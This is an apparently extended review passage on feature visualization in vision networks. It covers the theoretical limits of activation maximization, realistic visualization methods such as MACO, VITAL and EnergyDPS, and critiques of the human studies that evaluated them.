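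The check can also pass a misleading image. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs show every cow on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would do well on the check, although it hides that the unit responds only to the grass. They therefore treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Fel and colleagues similarly worried that a feature visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant.

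Dataset examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, so passing is not evidence that they explain a unit well. The comparison is also sensitive to position, because a layer's list has a separate entry for each channel at each place in the image. A feature visualization that repeats a dog's head all over the picture will have a different list from a photograph with one head in the middle, even if the heads look the same.

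These objections could explain a moderate score better than a score near 0. A visualization of an aeroplane without its sky should still have wings, which should make it more similar to an aeroplane than to a pizza.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the difference in processing might explain why people do worse with feature visualizations. But they checked output units of one network, while the human experiments mostly used channels from inside the network, so we can't tell from their check whether people struggle most with the units whose visualizations score lowest.

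*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check with Pearson correlation and also found that ordinary feature visualizations score poorly. Images made by optimizing a photograph instead of noise, with a penalty for moving away from the photograph's activations, scored higher than other photographs of the class. Starting from a photograph gives these images an advantage, but they show that an optimizer can raise an output without activating the earlier layers in an unnatural way, so the low scores are not an inevitable result of optimization.

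### What a maximum tells you about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to how the networks respond to real images. Few people would do this on purpose, but the result raises the question of when a feature visualization is guaranteed to be informative.

Mathematically, a unit is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. Activation maximization searches for the image that makes this number highest, and people then use that image to guess how the function responds to other images. The team worked out what one must already know about the function for such guesses to be reliable.

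In their setting, the reader gets more than the usual picture. They know the inputs that give the lowest and the highest activation, and they know both activations:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}).$$

The reader may use any rule to turn this information into a prediction for every other input. They can always ignore the pictures and predict the midpoint $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$ for every input. For a unit whose activations run from 0 to 10, this means predicting 5 each time, which is never wrong by more than 5.

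They proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the reader knows only that a neural network computes the function. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same $\Phi$ for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The reader therefore can't be sure whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum, which is roughly what people judge in the forced-choice experiments.

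Additional knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the reader knows about the function | Can they reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|
| A neural network computes it | No |
| It consists of flat or straight pieces joined together | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl) | No |
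| It can't change faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is small |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | Not in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

For the two simplest kinds of function, the reader can work out every value exactly. With one input, two known points fix the whole line. But a colour image has more than 100,000 inputs, so nobody can use this result for images. Convexity helps a little in predicting the size of an activation, since it could at best cut the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter.

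The row about a known rate of change is the most relevant to real networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that a function that changes slowly is also harder to fool with tiny changes to the pixels, so in theory feature visualizations should work better for adversarially robust networks. Consistent with this, Zimmermann and colleagues found that synthetic images helped people more on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. Feature visualizations and photographs also produced more similar activations in the robust network, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly stronger activation than the feature visualization.

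### How much weight the theorems can bear

The theorems show that every unit has a possible twin that would mislead the reader, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the twins are simple functions, which training could easily produce. How often it does so is an open problem, and solving it would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to find.

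People's scores suggest the worst case is not typical. In the main comparisons on Inception V1, participants were right 65 to 82 per cent of the time with feature visualizations, which would be very unlikely if they could learn nothing about the rest of the function from its peak. This is consistent with the theorems, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the units they see. But Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which units a person will read correctly.

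The theorems give no reason to expect photographs to help more. Two functions can respond most strongly to the same five or ten photographs and still behave very differently on others, even ones close to those. Seeing only a few examples of strong activation, real or synthetic, therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can predict how a function responds to other images.

The team also tested the theory's suggestion that people should find simpler units easier to understand. They took 84 units of Inception V1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people did with feature visualizations. For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs and ran 512 steps of optimization on each. They measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps, since the gradient of a linear function always points the same way.

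People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation was weaker when the team included all the steps, and how far the whole path strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02, p = 0.86). Because only some measures of simplicity correlated with people's scores, this is weak support, and the team calls it very preliminary.

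### Two functions with the same peak

If the theorems apply to both kinds of image, something else must explain why photographs help more. One possibility is that a unit responds most strongly to images unlike any photograph.

Suppose that an input is a single number between 0 and 1, and that all natural inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. In that range, two units behave in opposite ways:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 0.5 - x \qquad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 0.5.$$

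Above 0.5, both functions climb in a straight line to the same peak of 1 at $x = 0.9$, and then fall.

| Input $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Activation maximization starts from noise, which is not a natural input, so in this example it starts at $x = 0.7$. Both functions slope upwards there, and the optimizer ends at $x = 0.9$ for both. The feature visualizations are therefore identical, and nobody could tell from them that $f$ rises with $x$ over the natural range while $g$ falls.

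A dataset contains only natural inputs. Of these, 0.5 activates $f$ most and 0 activates $g$ most. Someone asked whether 0.1 or 0.4 activates each function more could choose the input closer to that function's top dataset example. They would correctly pick 0.4 for $f$ and 0.1 for $g$.

Dataset examples can still mislead. A third function could match $f$ from 0.4 upwards and equal 0 below that, so it would have the same top examples as $f$ but a different response to 0.25. But its top examples would at least come from the range the reader wants to know about.

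Geirhos and colleagues observed that feature visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so the peaks of real units also seem to lie outside the natural range. But people do better with feature visualizations than by guessing, so real units must be less misleading than $g$. The peak probably shares something with the photographs that activate the unit, such as a texture or a curve, and also has other features that matter only near the peak.

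### A higher activation can make a less recognizable image

The image with the highest activation does not always explain a unit best. Bladon and Bent (2026) found this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, where they applied activation maximization to a model of the brain. TRIBE v2 predicts how strongly each part of a person's cortex responds to a video, as a brain scanner would measure it. They optimized still images for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each.

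One of the regions was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. All five images for this region contained parts of faces, such as eyes, noses or the outline of a jaw, but the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like.

The best optimized greyscale image also produced a much stronger predicted response than a photograph of a face, 0.34 compared with 0.08. An optimized colour image reached nearly the same value as the greyscale one, but the optimizer had covered the face with a fine pink and teal texture. Bladon and Bent attribute part of its score to that texture, which the model responds to but which has little to do with faces.

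This finding is suggestive at best, because the researchers judged by eye how face-like the images were, compared them with a single photograph, and used only responses predicted by a model rather than measured in a brain. It does fit the other evidence that an optimizer can increase activation by adding things that don't help a person recognize the pattern.

Bladon and Bent recommend that researchers look at the images from several runs and choose a representative one, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This would give clearer pictures, but the researcher's expectations can influence the choice. Someone who expects a face might pick the most face-like image, even if another image better shows what drives the response. Kriegeskorte's worry about handpicked units would then also apply to the images chosen for a single unit.

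### Other candidate reasons

Most people are used to looking at photographs but not optimized images. This unfamiliarity could explain why some participants found the synthetic images exhausting, and why people who had studied the same ones often disagreed. Borowski and colleagues noticed that some units were hard because it was unclear which of several similarities between the reference and query images mattered. Optimized images probably make this worse, because people can't tell which patches of colour belong to one object as easily as they can in a photograph.

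If feature visualizations help less mainly because they are unfamiliar, experience should make them more useful. Experts did no better than lay people in the second lab experiment, but people could count as experts without having worked with feature visualizations. No participants in these experiments trained long enough to show whether people can learn to read the visualizations.

Another possible reason is that some units are polysemantic. Suppose a unit responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Its nine top photographs might include five cats and four cars, which a person can easily sort into two groups. A feature visualization might show only cats, or a mixture that looks like neither. Zimmermann and colleagues say that making feature visualizations diverse enough to cover everything a unit responds to is an unsolved challenge.

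Feature visualizations also show only what activates a unit most strongly. Borowski and colleagues pointed out that they may miss a feature that brings a unit to, say, 70 per cent of its maximum. Work on language models suggests that such intermediate activations can have their own meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own average. The paper therefore assigns each concept to a range of a neuron's activations instead of to the whole neuron. If units in vision networks work the same way, a feature visualization shows only the concept that produces the highest activations.

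This can't fully explain why photographs help more, because the reference photographs also came from the extreme end of the range. The difference may be one of degree, since the unit could receive even the strongest photograph in normal use, while an optimized image can be far beyond anything it will ever receive.

Networks may also respond to patterns that people can't see, a possibility that Borowski and colleagues raised because of adversarial examples. If such patterns cause part of a unit's response, a regularizer that removes static may remove some of them too, and people would attribute too much of the response to the visible shapes that remain. Photographs contain whatever the network normally responds to, visible or not, so a person can match them by their overall subject without seeing the pattern.

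Several of these reasons could be true at once, and the human experiments weren't designed to separate them. Researchers could do that by varying one factor at a time. For example, they could test people before and after long training with synthetic images, or compare units that respond to one thing with units that respond to several.

### Still useful for forming hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualization a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network, but they recommend it for exploration, not confirmation. A researcher might see stripes in a feature visualization, suspect that the unit responds to stripes, and then test this on photographs with and without stripes. The feature visualization alone would not count as evidence that the suspicion is right.

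They also advise researchers to combine feature visualizations with other methods, including dataset examples, and to run the layer-by-layer check on any new method. Adding dataset examples doesn't remove the risk of deliberate deception, because someone with access to a network can also change which photographs activate a unit most. For stronger guarantees, they say researchers could either abandon activation maximization for something quite different or build networks they know more about from the start, for instance by making the units more linear.

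## Do more realistic visualizations help people more?

If feature visualizations help people less because they look unnatural, more natural ones should help more. Several groups have built methods on this idea, and people did better with the new images than with those of the 2017 method. But none of the studies had some participants learn from dataset examples instead, so they can't show whether the new images are as useful as those examples. Realism also creates a problem, because it has to come from something other than the unit.

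### Borrowing realism from a generator

One way to get realistic pictures is to let the optimizer search only among images that a second network, the generator, can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Dosovitskiy and his coauthor Thomas Brox had already trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. They trained it to make reconstructions that matched the original photograph, produced similar activations, and fooled another network that tried to tell reconstructions from real images.

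To visualize a unit, the team kept both networks fixed and adjusted only the code $y$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\,\big[\,a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y\rVert\,\big],$$

where $G(y)$ is the picture that the generator draws from the code and $a$ is the unit's activation for that picture. They also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs typically produce. The results looked almost like photographs, with whole objects in plausible settings.

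The team argued for synthetic images with the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters to the response, but if an optimized image for the unit also contains grass, the grass probably matters. Using a generator weakens this argument, because a generator trained on photographs in which mowers nearly always stand on grass may draw the grass whether or not the unit responds to it. *Feature Visualization* described the same problem a year later.

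Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator shaped their pictures. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then visualized the output units of all three networks with the same generator, which had not been trained on altered images. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

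They also asked why some pictures showed only patches of fur instead of a whole dog. They took five classes with this problem, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a typical view into classes of their own. Units trained on these photographs produced pictures of whole buses and whole cats. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs and 3 per cent of the tabby cat photographs in the original training set showed the whole object this way, compared with 49 per cent for the brambling, a bird whose pictures had come out well.

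These tests show that the generator passes on large differences between units. It could still add small details, since a quartered dog is a much bigger change than grass under a mower. Other results in the same paper show the generator's influence. The pictures got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet, which the generator had learned from, and the method drew the faces of people and animals poorly even for units that respond to faces. A reader who sees a blurred face can't tell whether the unit or the generator caused the blur.

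The pictures may also add little to what photographs show. *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a follow-up to the same method, reports that the method's images for a class closely match the photographs that most activate the class unit, and vary less than real photographs of the class. The paper added a further constraint to make the images more varied.

### Steering a diffusion model with words

Recent methods replace the generator with a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. It leaves the model unchanged and optimizes the words of the prompt until the picture strongly activates the chosen unit.

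This makes the pictures realistic, but whatever the method finds out about the unit has to fit in a short text. That suits an output unit for "barometer" better than a channel that responds to a particular curve. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, tested *DEXTER* on one feature inside DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. *DEXTER*'s best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods tested reached about 15.

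The same team showed that a strong activation doesn't guarantee that the unit shaped the picture. They steered a diffusion model towards both a feature in DINOv3 and a text description of a great white shark. As they increased the text's influence, the subject of the pictures changed, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Someone who saw only one of these pictures and its activation would have no reason to suspect that the text had determined most of the content.

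### MACO: fixing how strong each wave is

Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking images without a generator. Their method, MACO ("magnitude constrained optimization"), builds on the 2017 method, which adjusts an image's Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient describes one wave pattern by its magnitude, which is the wave's strength, and its phase, which is the position of its crests. Earlier perception experiments had found that people recognize objects mainly from the phase.

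The 2017 method lets the optimizer change both parts. Fel and colleagues used it on the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer and compared the average strength of each wave in the resulting images with its average in ImageNet photographs. The optimized images had far more of their energy in fine detail than the photographs did. They did not see this difference with older networks such as VGG, which may be why the 2017 method looked good when researchers developed it.

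MACO therefore allows the optimizer to change only the phase:

1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs and take the average, $r$. This has to happen only once.
2. Choose starting values for the phases, $\varphi$.
3. Combine $r$ and $\varphi$ into an image.
4. Cut out a random part of the image, on average a quarter of it, enlarge it and add a little noise.
5. Run the result through the network and change the phases in the direction that raises the unit's activation.
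6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 256 times in the team's tests.

In one line, the optimizer looks for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns Fourier coefficients into an image and $\tau$ stands for the random cropping and noise. The method has no penalty term and so no penalty weight to tune. It also halves the number of values to optimize.

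The team adds an optional transparency mask. During optimization they record how strongly the gradient acts on each part of the image, then fade out the parts where it was weak so that readers don't mistake leftover background for something the unit responds to.

Fixing the magnitude is a much weaker constraint than using a generator. It rules out static, but an image can have the same mixture of coarse and fine waves as an average photograph and still look like clouds, because the phases determine where edges and shapes appear. The shapes in a MACO image come from the network, apart from the effects of cropping and noise.

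### The human test of MACO

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with the covered-square task, in which people choose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. They recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174. Three groups saw a reference grid of four images for each unit. One group's images came from the 2017 method, another's from MACO with the transparency mask, and the third's from MACO without the mask. A fourth group saw no reference images.

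The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The team picked 19 ImageNet classes, such as "peacock", "hot dog" and "computer mouse". Every participant completed 57 trials, one for each class in each network.

The square in the correct copy originally often hid plain background, and in a pilot with 42 people, even those without reference images chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. So for the main experiment, the team moved that square onto another object in the photograph or another part of the same object.

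They reported the results in log-odds. If someone is right with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The figures below are differences in log-odds between groups, each with a standard error of 0.13.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | Yes |
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | Yes |
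| MACO without mask, against the 2017 method | 0.66 | Yes |
| MACO with mask, against the 2017 method | 0.43 | Yes |
| The 2017 method, against no images | about 0.26 (by subtraction) | No |

Adding 0.92 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.92} \approx 2.5$. If people without images were right 60 per cent of the time, for example, this would raise the odds from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to about 3.8, or 79 per cent correct.

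From the same baseline, the 2017 method's gain of 0.26 in log-odds would give 66 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues had found a rise from 60 to 67 per cent with that method, or 0.30 in log-odds. The two estimates are almost the same, although the 2017 method was significantly better than no images only in the earlier experiment. The new result is the much larger gain with MACO.

The two MACO groups did not differ significantly, so the mask had no clear effect. People found the vision transformer harder than ResNet50 (by 0.49) and VGG16 (by 0.35). The analysis assumed that the benefit of each kind of image was the same for all three networks. A statistical model that let the benefit vary by network fitted almost equally well, so the study provides little evidence on whether MACO's advantage grows in larger networks.

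### Why the gain may not carry over to dataset examples

Fel and colleagues did not test dataset examples. MACO might also beat photographs, since photographs tied with the 2017 images in the earlier experiment with covered squares. However, that experiment tested channels inside Inception V1, and the tie may not hold for the output units that Fel and colleagues used.

The difference matters because each output unit stands for a named class. Someone who recognizes a hot dog in the MACO image only has to find the copy in which the hot dog is still visible. They could learn the same thing from four photographs of hot dogs, probably more clearly, and they might learn it from the words "hot dog". MACO's advantage over the 2017 method shows that people could recognize the object more often, but not that MACO images isolate which aspect of a hot dog drives the unit, or that they help with an inner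 channel that has no name.

The team also excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance (about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57). Careless participants would mostly score around chance, so this rule may have removed people whom the reference images had misled. If one group had more of them than another, the exclusion changed the comparison, but the paper does not break the 17 down by group.

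Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, suggests repeating the study with meaningful directions in a layer instead of single neurons. Such directions don't come with class names either, so this would be a harder test of the images.

### VITAL: copying the activations of real photographs

Görgün and colleagues went further towards real images. Their method, VITAL, searches for an image that produces the same kind of activations in the network as a set of real reference images, rather than one that maximizes a unit's activation.

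For an output unit, the references are 50 random training photographs of that unit's class. For a unit inside the network, the team cuts the training photographs into patches and takes the ones that activate the unit most strongly, using no more than one per photograph. They compare the synthetic image's activations with those of the references, channel by channel, in several layers.

The comparison ignores where in the image an activation occurs. Suppose a channel has four positions. For the synthetic image, its activations are 3, 9, 1 and 7. For the references, the activations, sorted from low to high and averaged over all the images, are 0, 1, 2 and 8. VITAL sorts the synthetic values too and pairs them by rank, so that 1 should become 0, 3 should become 1, 7 should become 2 and 9 should become 8. The optimizer changes the image to reduce the average squared difference, which is

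$$\frac{(1-0)^2+(3-1)^2+(7-2)^2+(9-8)^2}{4} = 7.75.$$

Most of this penalty comes from the 7. The references have one strong response in this channel and the synthetic image has two. An image with a dog's head repeated all over it would have too many strong responses and receive a large penalty, so the method discourages the repetition that makes many feature visualizations hard to read.

For inner units, matching the references can add irrelevant features to the visualization. If a unit responds to beaks, its strongest patches may also contain grass, which the optimizer would copy. The team therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before comparing. They get the score by tracing the unit's activation back through the network and dividing it among the earlier activations that produced it. Grass that contributes nothing to the beak unit then has little weight.

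For output units, Görgün and colleagues normally leave the relevance scores out. When they included them for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of its spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the way the network decides. By this account, the more readable picture shows the whole mushroom because people expect it and the photographs contain it, not because the unit needs it.

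### What people made of VITAL images

In the main user study, 58 volunteers answered three groups of questions.

- They read the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it, for ten classes. The competing methods were MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that also uses the statistics of real activations.
- They saw real image patches that strongly activate an inner unit and rated from 1 to 5 how well each synthetic image matched them, for ten units. Here VITAL competed with MACO, because DeepInversion can't visualize inner units.
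- They described a synthetic image in their own words, for nine images. A language program then measured how close each description was to the name of the class.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the two rating tasks, it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the description task, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', and its worst 5 per cent of images scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

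The description task is the most informative of the three because participants had neither the class name nor real images to guide them, but it covered only output units. The rating task for inner units is nearly circular. VITAL makes its image by imitating the patches that activate the unit most, and participants rated how well the image matched highly activating patches. MACO had no access to such patches. A high rating shows that the imitation succeeded, but not whether anyone understood the unit better.

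A second study followed the covered-square task with 42 people, using four output units and nine inner units from ResNet50. The table gives the share of correct answers, with average confidence (out of 3) in brackets.

| Units | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output units | 100% (2.81) | 100% (2.62) | 92.9% (2.51) | 90.5% (2.45) |
| Inner units | 95.2% (2.43) | not possible | 88.9% (2.14) | 87.3% (2.05) |

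These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the output units and 126 for the inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL led MACO by three answers on output units and eight on inner units. The lead on output units could easily be chance, and the lead on inner units is borderline.

The scores are also suspiciously high. With the 2017 method, people were right on 87 per cent of trials in this study, compared with 67 per cent in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, for inner units in both cases. The trials in this study were probably much easier. Fel and colleagues found in their pilot that people could reach 83 per cent with nothing to study, and Görgün and colleagues report no group without images, so we can't tell how much any of the images helped.

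The older methods may have been at a disadvantage too. Görgün and colleagues separately compared how strongly synthetic images and the top 50 photographs activated 90 inner units of ResNet50. VITAL images activated the units slightly more than the photographs did. Images from MACO and the 2017 method activated them less, although these methods are supposed to maximize activation. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tuned the 2017 method separately for each unit, its images activated units in the same kind of network at least as strongly as every photograph. A better-tuned version of the 2017 method might also have helped people more.

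### What does a VITAL image add to its own reference images?

Neither study had people learn from real images instead of synthetic ones. The main study used real images only as the standard that the synthetic ones had to match. This omission matters more for VITAL than for MACO, because VITAL needs a set of well-chosen photographs to make its visualizations, and a researcher could show people those photographs instead.

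The images depend heavily on the reference photographs. When the team added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognized the class in 47 per cent of the resulting images, down from 67 per cent. ResNet50, the network under study, still assigned almost every image to the intended class. The network and the unit were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the photographs. When the team chose references at random, regardless of class, the images lost their meaning altogether.

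A VITAL image might still add something because it condenses 50 photographs into one picture, which could save the reader from searching for what they share. With relevance scores, it should also leave out the grass around the beak, which is close to what advocates of feature visualization originally hoped for. To test whether people benefit, one group could study the VITAL image and another the patches it came from, and both could then predict the unit's response to new photographs. The patches are a strong alternative because they already leave out most of the surroundings.

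Görgün and colleagues also use VITAL to separate the meanings of polysemantic units. One channel of ResNet50, for example, responds to burritos and to the bodies of dogs. They group the image patches that activate the channel most strongly and make one image per group. The images are clear, but most of the separation comes from the grouping, and a researcher could show a few real patches from each group instead.

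VITAL would probably do well on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, which tests whether a visualization activates a network's layers the way photographs do. That would be weak evidence in its favour, because VITAL optimizes for something very similar.

### Explaining a unit with a whole range of images

Zhou and colleagues argue that the explanation of a unit should be a distribution, meaning a rule for how likely each possible image is to appear as an example, rather than one extreme image or a handful of the photographs that activate it most. They want the distribution's images to activate the unit strongly on average and, subject to that, to differ as little as possible from natural images.

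They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $q(x)$ its probability in the explanation, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_x q(x)\,\big[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big],$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare in nature. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least some chosen level $m$, the one with the smallest divergence is

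$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ increases with $m$. Every natural image stays possible, but strongly activating images become more likely.

Suppose there are only three kinds of natural image, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Activation | Share of natural images | Share in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 42.6% |
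| 1 | 9% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 25.9% |

The top dataset examples would all come from the last row. The explanation gives that row 26 times its natural share, but it also includes images with moderate activations, which the usual displays leave out.

Zhou and colleagues criticize top dataset examples for their hard cut-off. Strongly activating images are rare, so most images that pass a threshold lie just above it, and a small change in the threshold can add or remove many of them. They prove that, for the same average activation, their distribution is at least as close to the distribution of natural images as the one with a cut-off. They call this closeness "interpretability", but the proof is about probabilities and doesn't show whether people understand the images better.

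### EnergyDPS and its evidence

To draw images from the distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs. The method, called EnergyDPS, needs no text and no extra training:

1. Start from an image of pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate what the finished picture will look like.
3. Calculate how the unit's activation for this estimate would change if the noisy image changed.
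4. Remove a little noise as usual, and also push the image in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

The result only approximates the ideal distribution, because an exact version would need a correction at each step that nobody knows how to compute directly.

The team compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers Stable Diffusion through an optimized prompt. They tested the methods on 100 random features of DINOv3, which they had found with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They adjusted every method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the top four photographs. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four images per feature without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly they could see it, from 1 to 4.

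| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but they disagreed about by how much. Person 1 scored it almost the same as MACO, while Person 3 gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, nearly the lowest score possible. In the paper's summary, the four people's average scores are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The individual scores average 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, so it is unclear whether DiffExplainer or MACO came second. The raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

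The ratings show that people could see a common theme in the images, but they don't show that the feature responds to that theme. A diffusion model trained to generate ImageNet photographs will tend to produce four recognizable scenes, so raters may see a theme that comes from the diffusion model. A better test would be to have raters use their descriptions to predict the feature's response to new photographs. The team also didn't have raters judge the top photographs, though the paper's figures show these next to the synthetic images.

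The type of unit visualized mattered nearly as much as the visualization method. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.90 for 100 features of DINOv3 but only 2.24 for 100 random neurons, probably because many neurons are polysemantic.

The images also depend on what the diffusion model has learned. When the team replaced it with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. The team concludes that readers should interpret the explanations relative to the chosen diffusion model. The 2016 generator posed the same dilemma. EnergyDPS avoids the limits of a text prompt, but it still gets its realism from a second network.

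For one feature, EnergyDPS images with low activations showed green surfaces and painted lines like those of a tennis court, and images with high activations showed a tennis ball. A person who saw only the strongest images would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and would miss the court. Showing people the weaker images too could help them with the less extreme query images on which they did so badly in the nine-network study, but nobody has tested EnergyDPS images on that task. Photographs from the middle of the activation range might also show the court.

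### Realism against activation

MACO's design makes it possible to measure what is lost by making visualizations more realistic. Fel and colleagues removed its parts one after another and generated images for the output units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They measured the distance between each image and real photographs of the class, calculated from the network's own activations, where a lower value means a more plausible image. They also measured how strongly each image activated the class unit.

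| Version | Distance from real photographs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 5.1 |
| without the transparency mask | 618 | 5.1 |
| also without random cropping | 680 | 8.2 |
| also without added noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| The 2017 method | 673 | 3.2 |
| The 2017 method without random changes | 736 | 12.4 |

Without cropping and noise, MACO's images activated the unit more than twice as strongly but were further from real photographs. The 2017 method shows the same pattern. So an image that looks like a typical member of the class isn't the one that activates the unit most. But the trade-off between realism and activation isn't strict, since the full version of MACO beat the full 2017 method on both.

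High activation isn't useful to a reader in itself. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly their images activated a unit and how recognizable the images were, and people in the MACO study did better with images that were closer to photographs. If the aim is to help people predict responses to ordinary photographs, giving up some activation for plausibility seems worthwhile.

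Making visualizations more realistic is a worse tradeoff when the aim is to find out that a network relies on something it shouldn't. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal this, and such an image would score badly on their own measures.

A network might learn to recognize a disease from a fine, regular pattern that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. An unconstrained optimizer would fill the picture with that pattern. MACO can't make any wave stronger than it is in the average photograph, so the pattern would be faint at most. EnergyDPS would draw it only if its diffusion model had learned to produce such patterns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural.

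## Do feature visualizations help when combined with other evidence?

Researchers rarely use feature visualizations alone. They usually also look at dataset examples for the same unit, and sometimes add heatmaps or further tests. Defenders of the method can fairly object that most experiments with people tested a way of working that few researchers follow. But the experiments so far don't show that people understand a unit better when they see feature visualizations in addition to dataset examples.

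Olah and colleagues acknowledged in *Feature Visualization* that the method was not enough by itself, and called it a building block to combine with other tools. OpenAI Microscope, a website for browsing the units of vision networks, shows feature visualizations and dataset examples for each unit. Cammarata and colleagues argue in *Curve Detectors* that the two together are strong evidence of what a unit does, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that looking at both is common practice.

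The objection can mean that a quick look at feature visualizations and dataset examples together is enough to understand a unit, or that feature visualizations are useful as one part of a long investigation. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

### How one team checked the curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* is the most thorough example. Cammarata and colleagues studied ten units in an early layer of Inception V1 that seemed to respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. They chose curves partly because they are easy to draw with a computer, and partly because the layer is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

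They claimed that curves themselves cause the response, not something that merely appears alongside curves. They also claimed that the units respond to many sizes of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture, that the units have no important second function, and that the ten together cover all orientations. The team used several kinds of test because no single one could support all four claims.

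| What the team did | What they found | What this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images for the units, with a diversity term | Curves every time | Units that respond about equally to several unrelated things |
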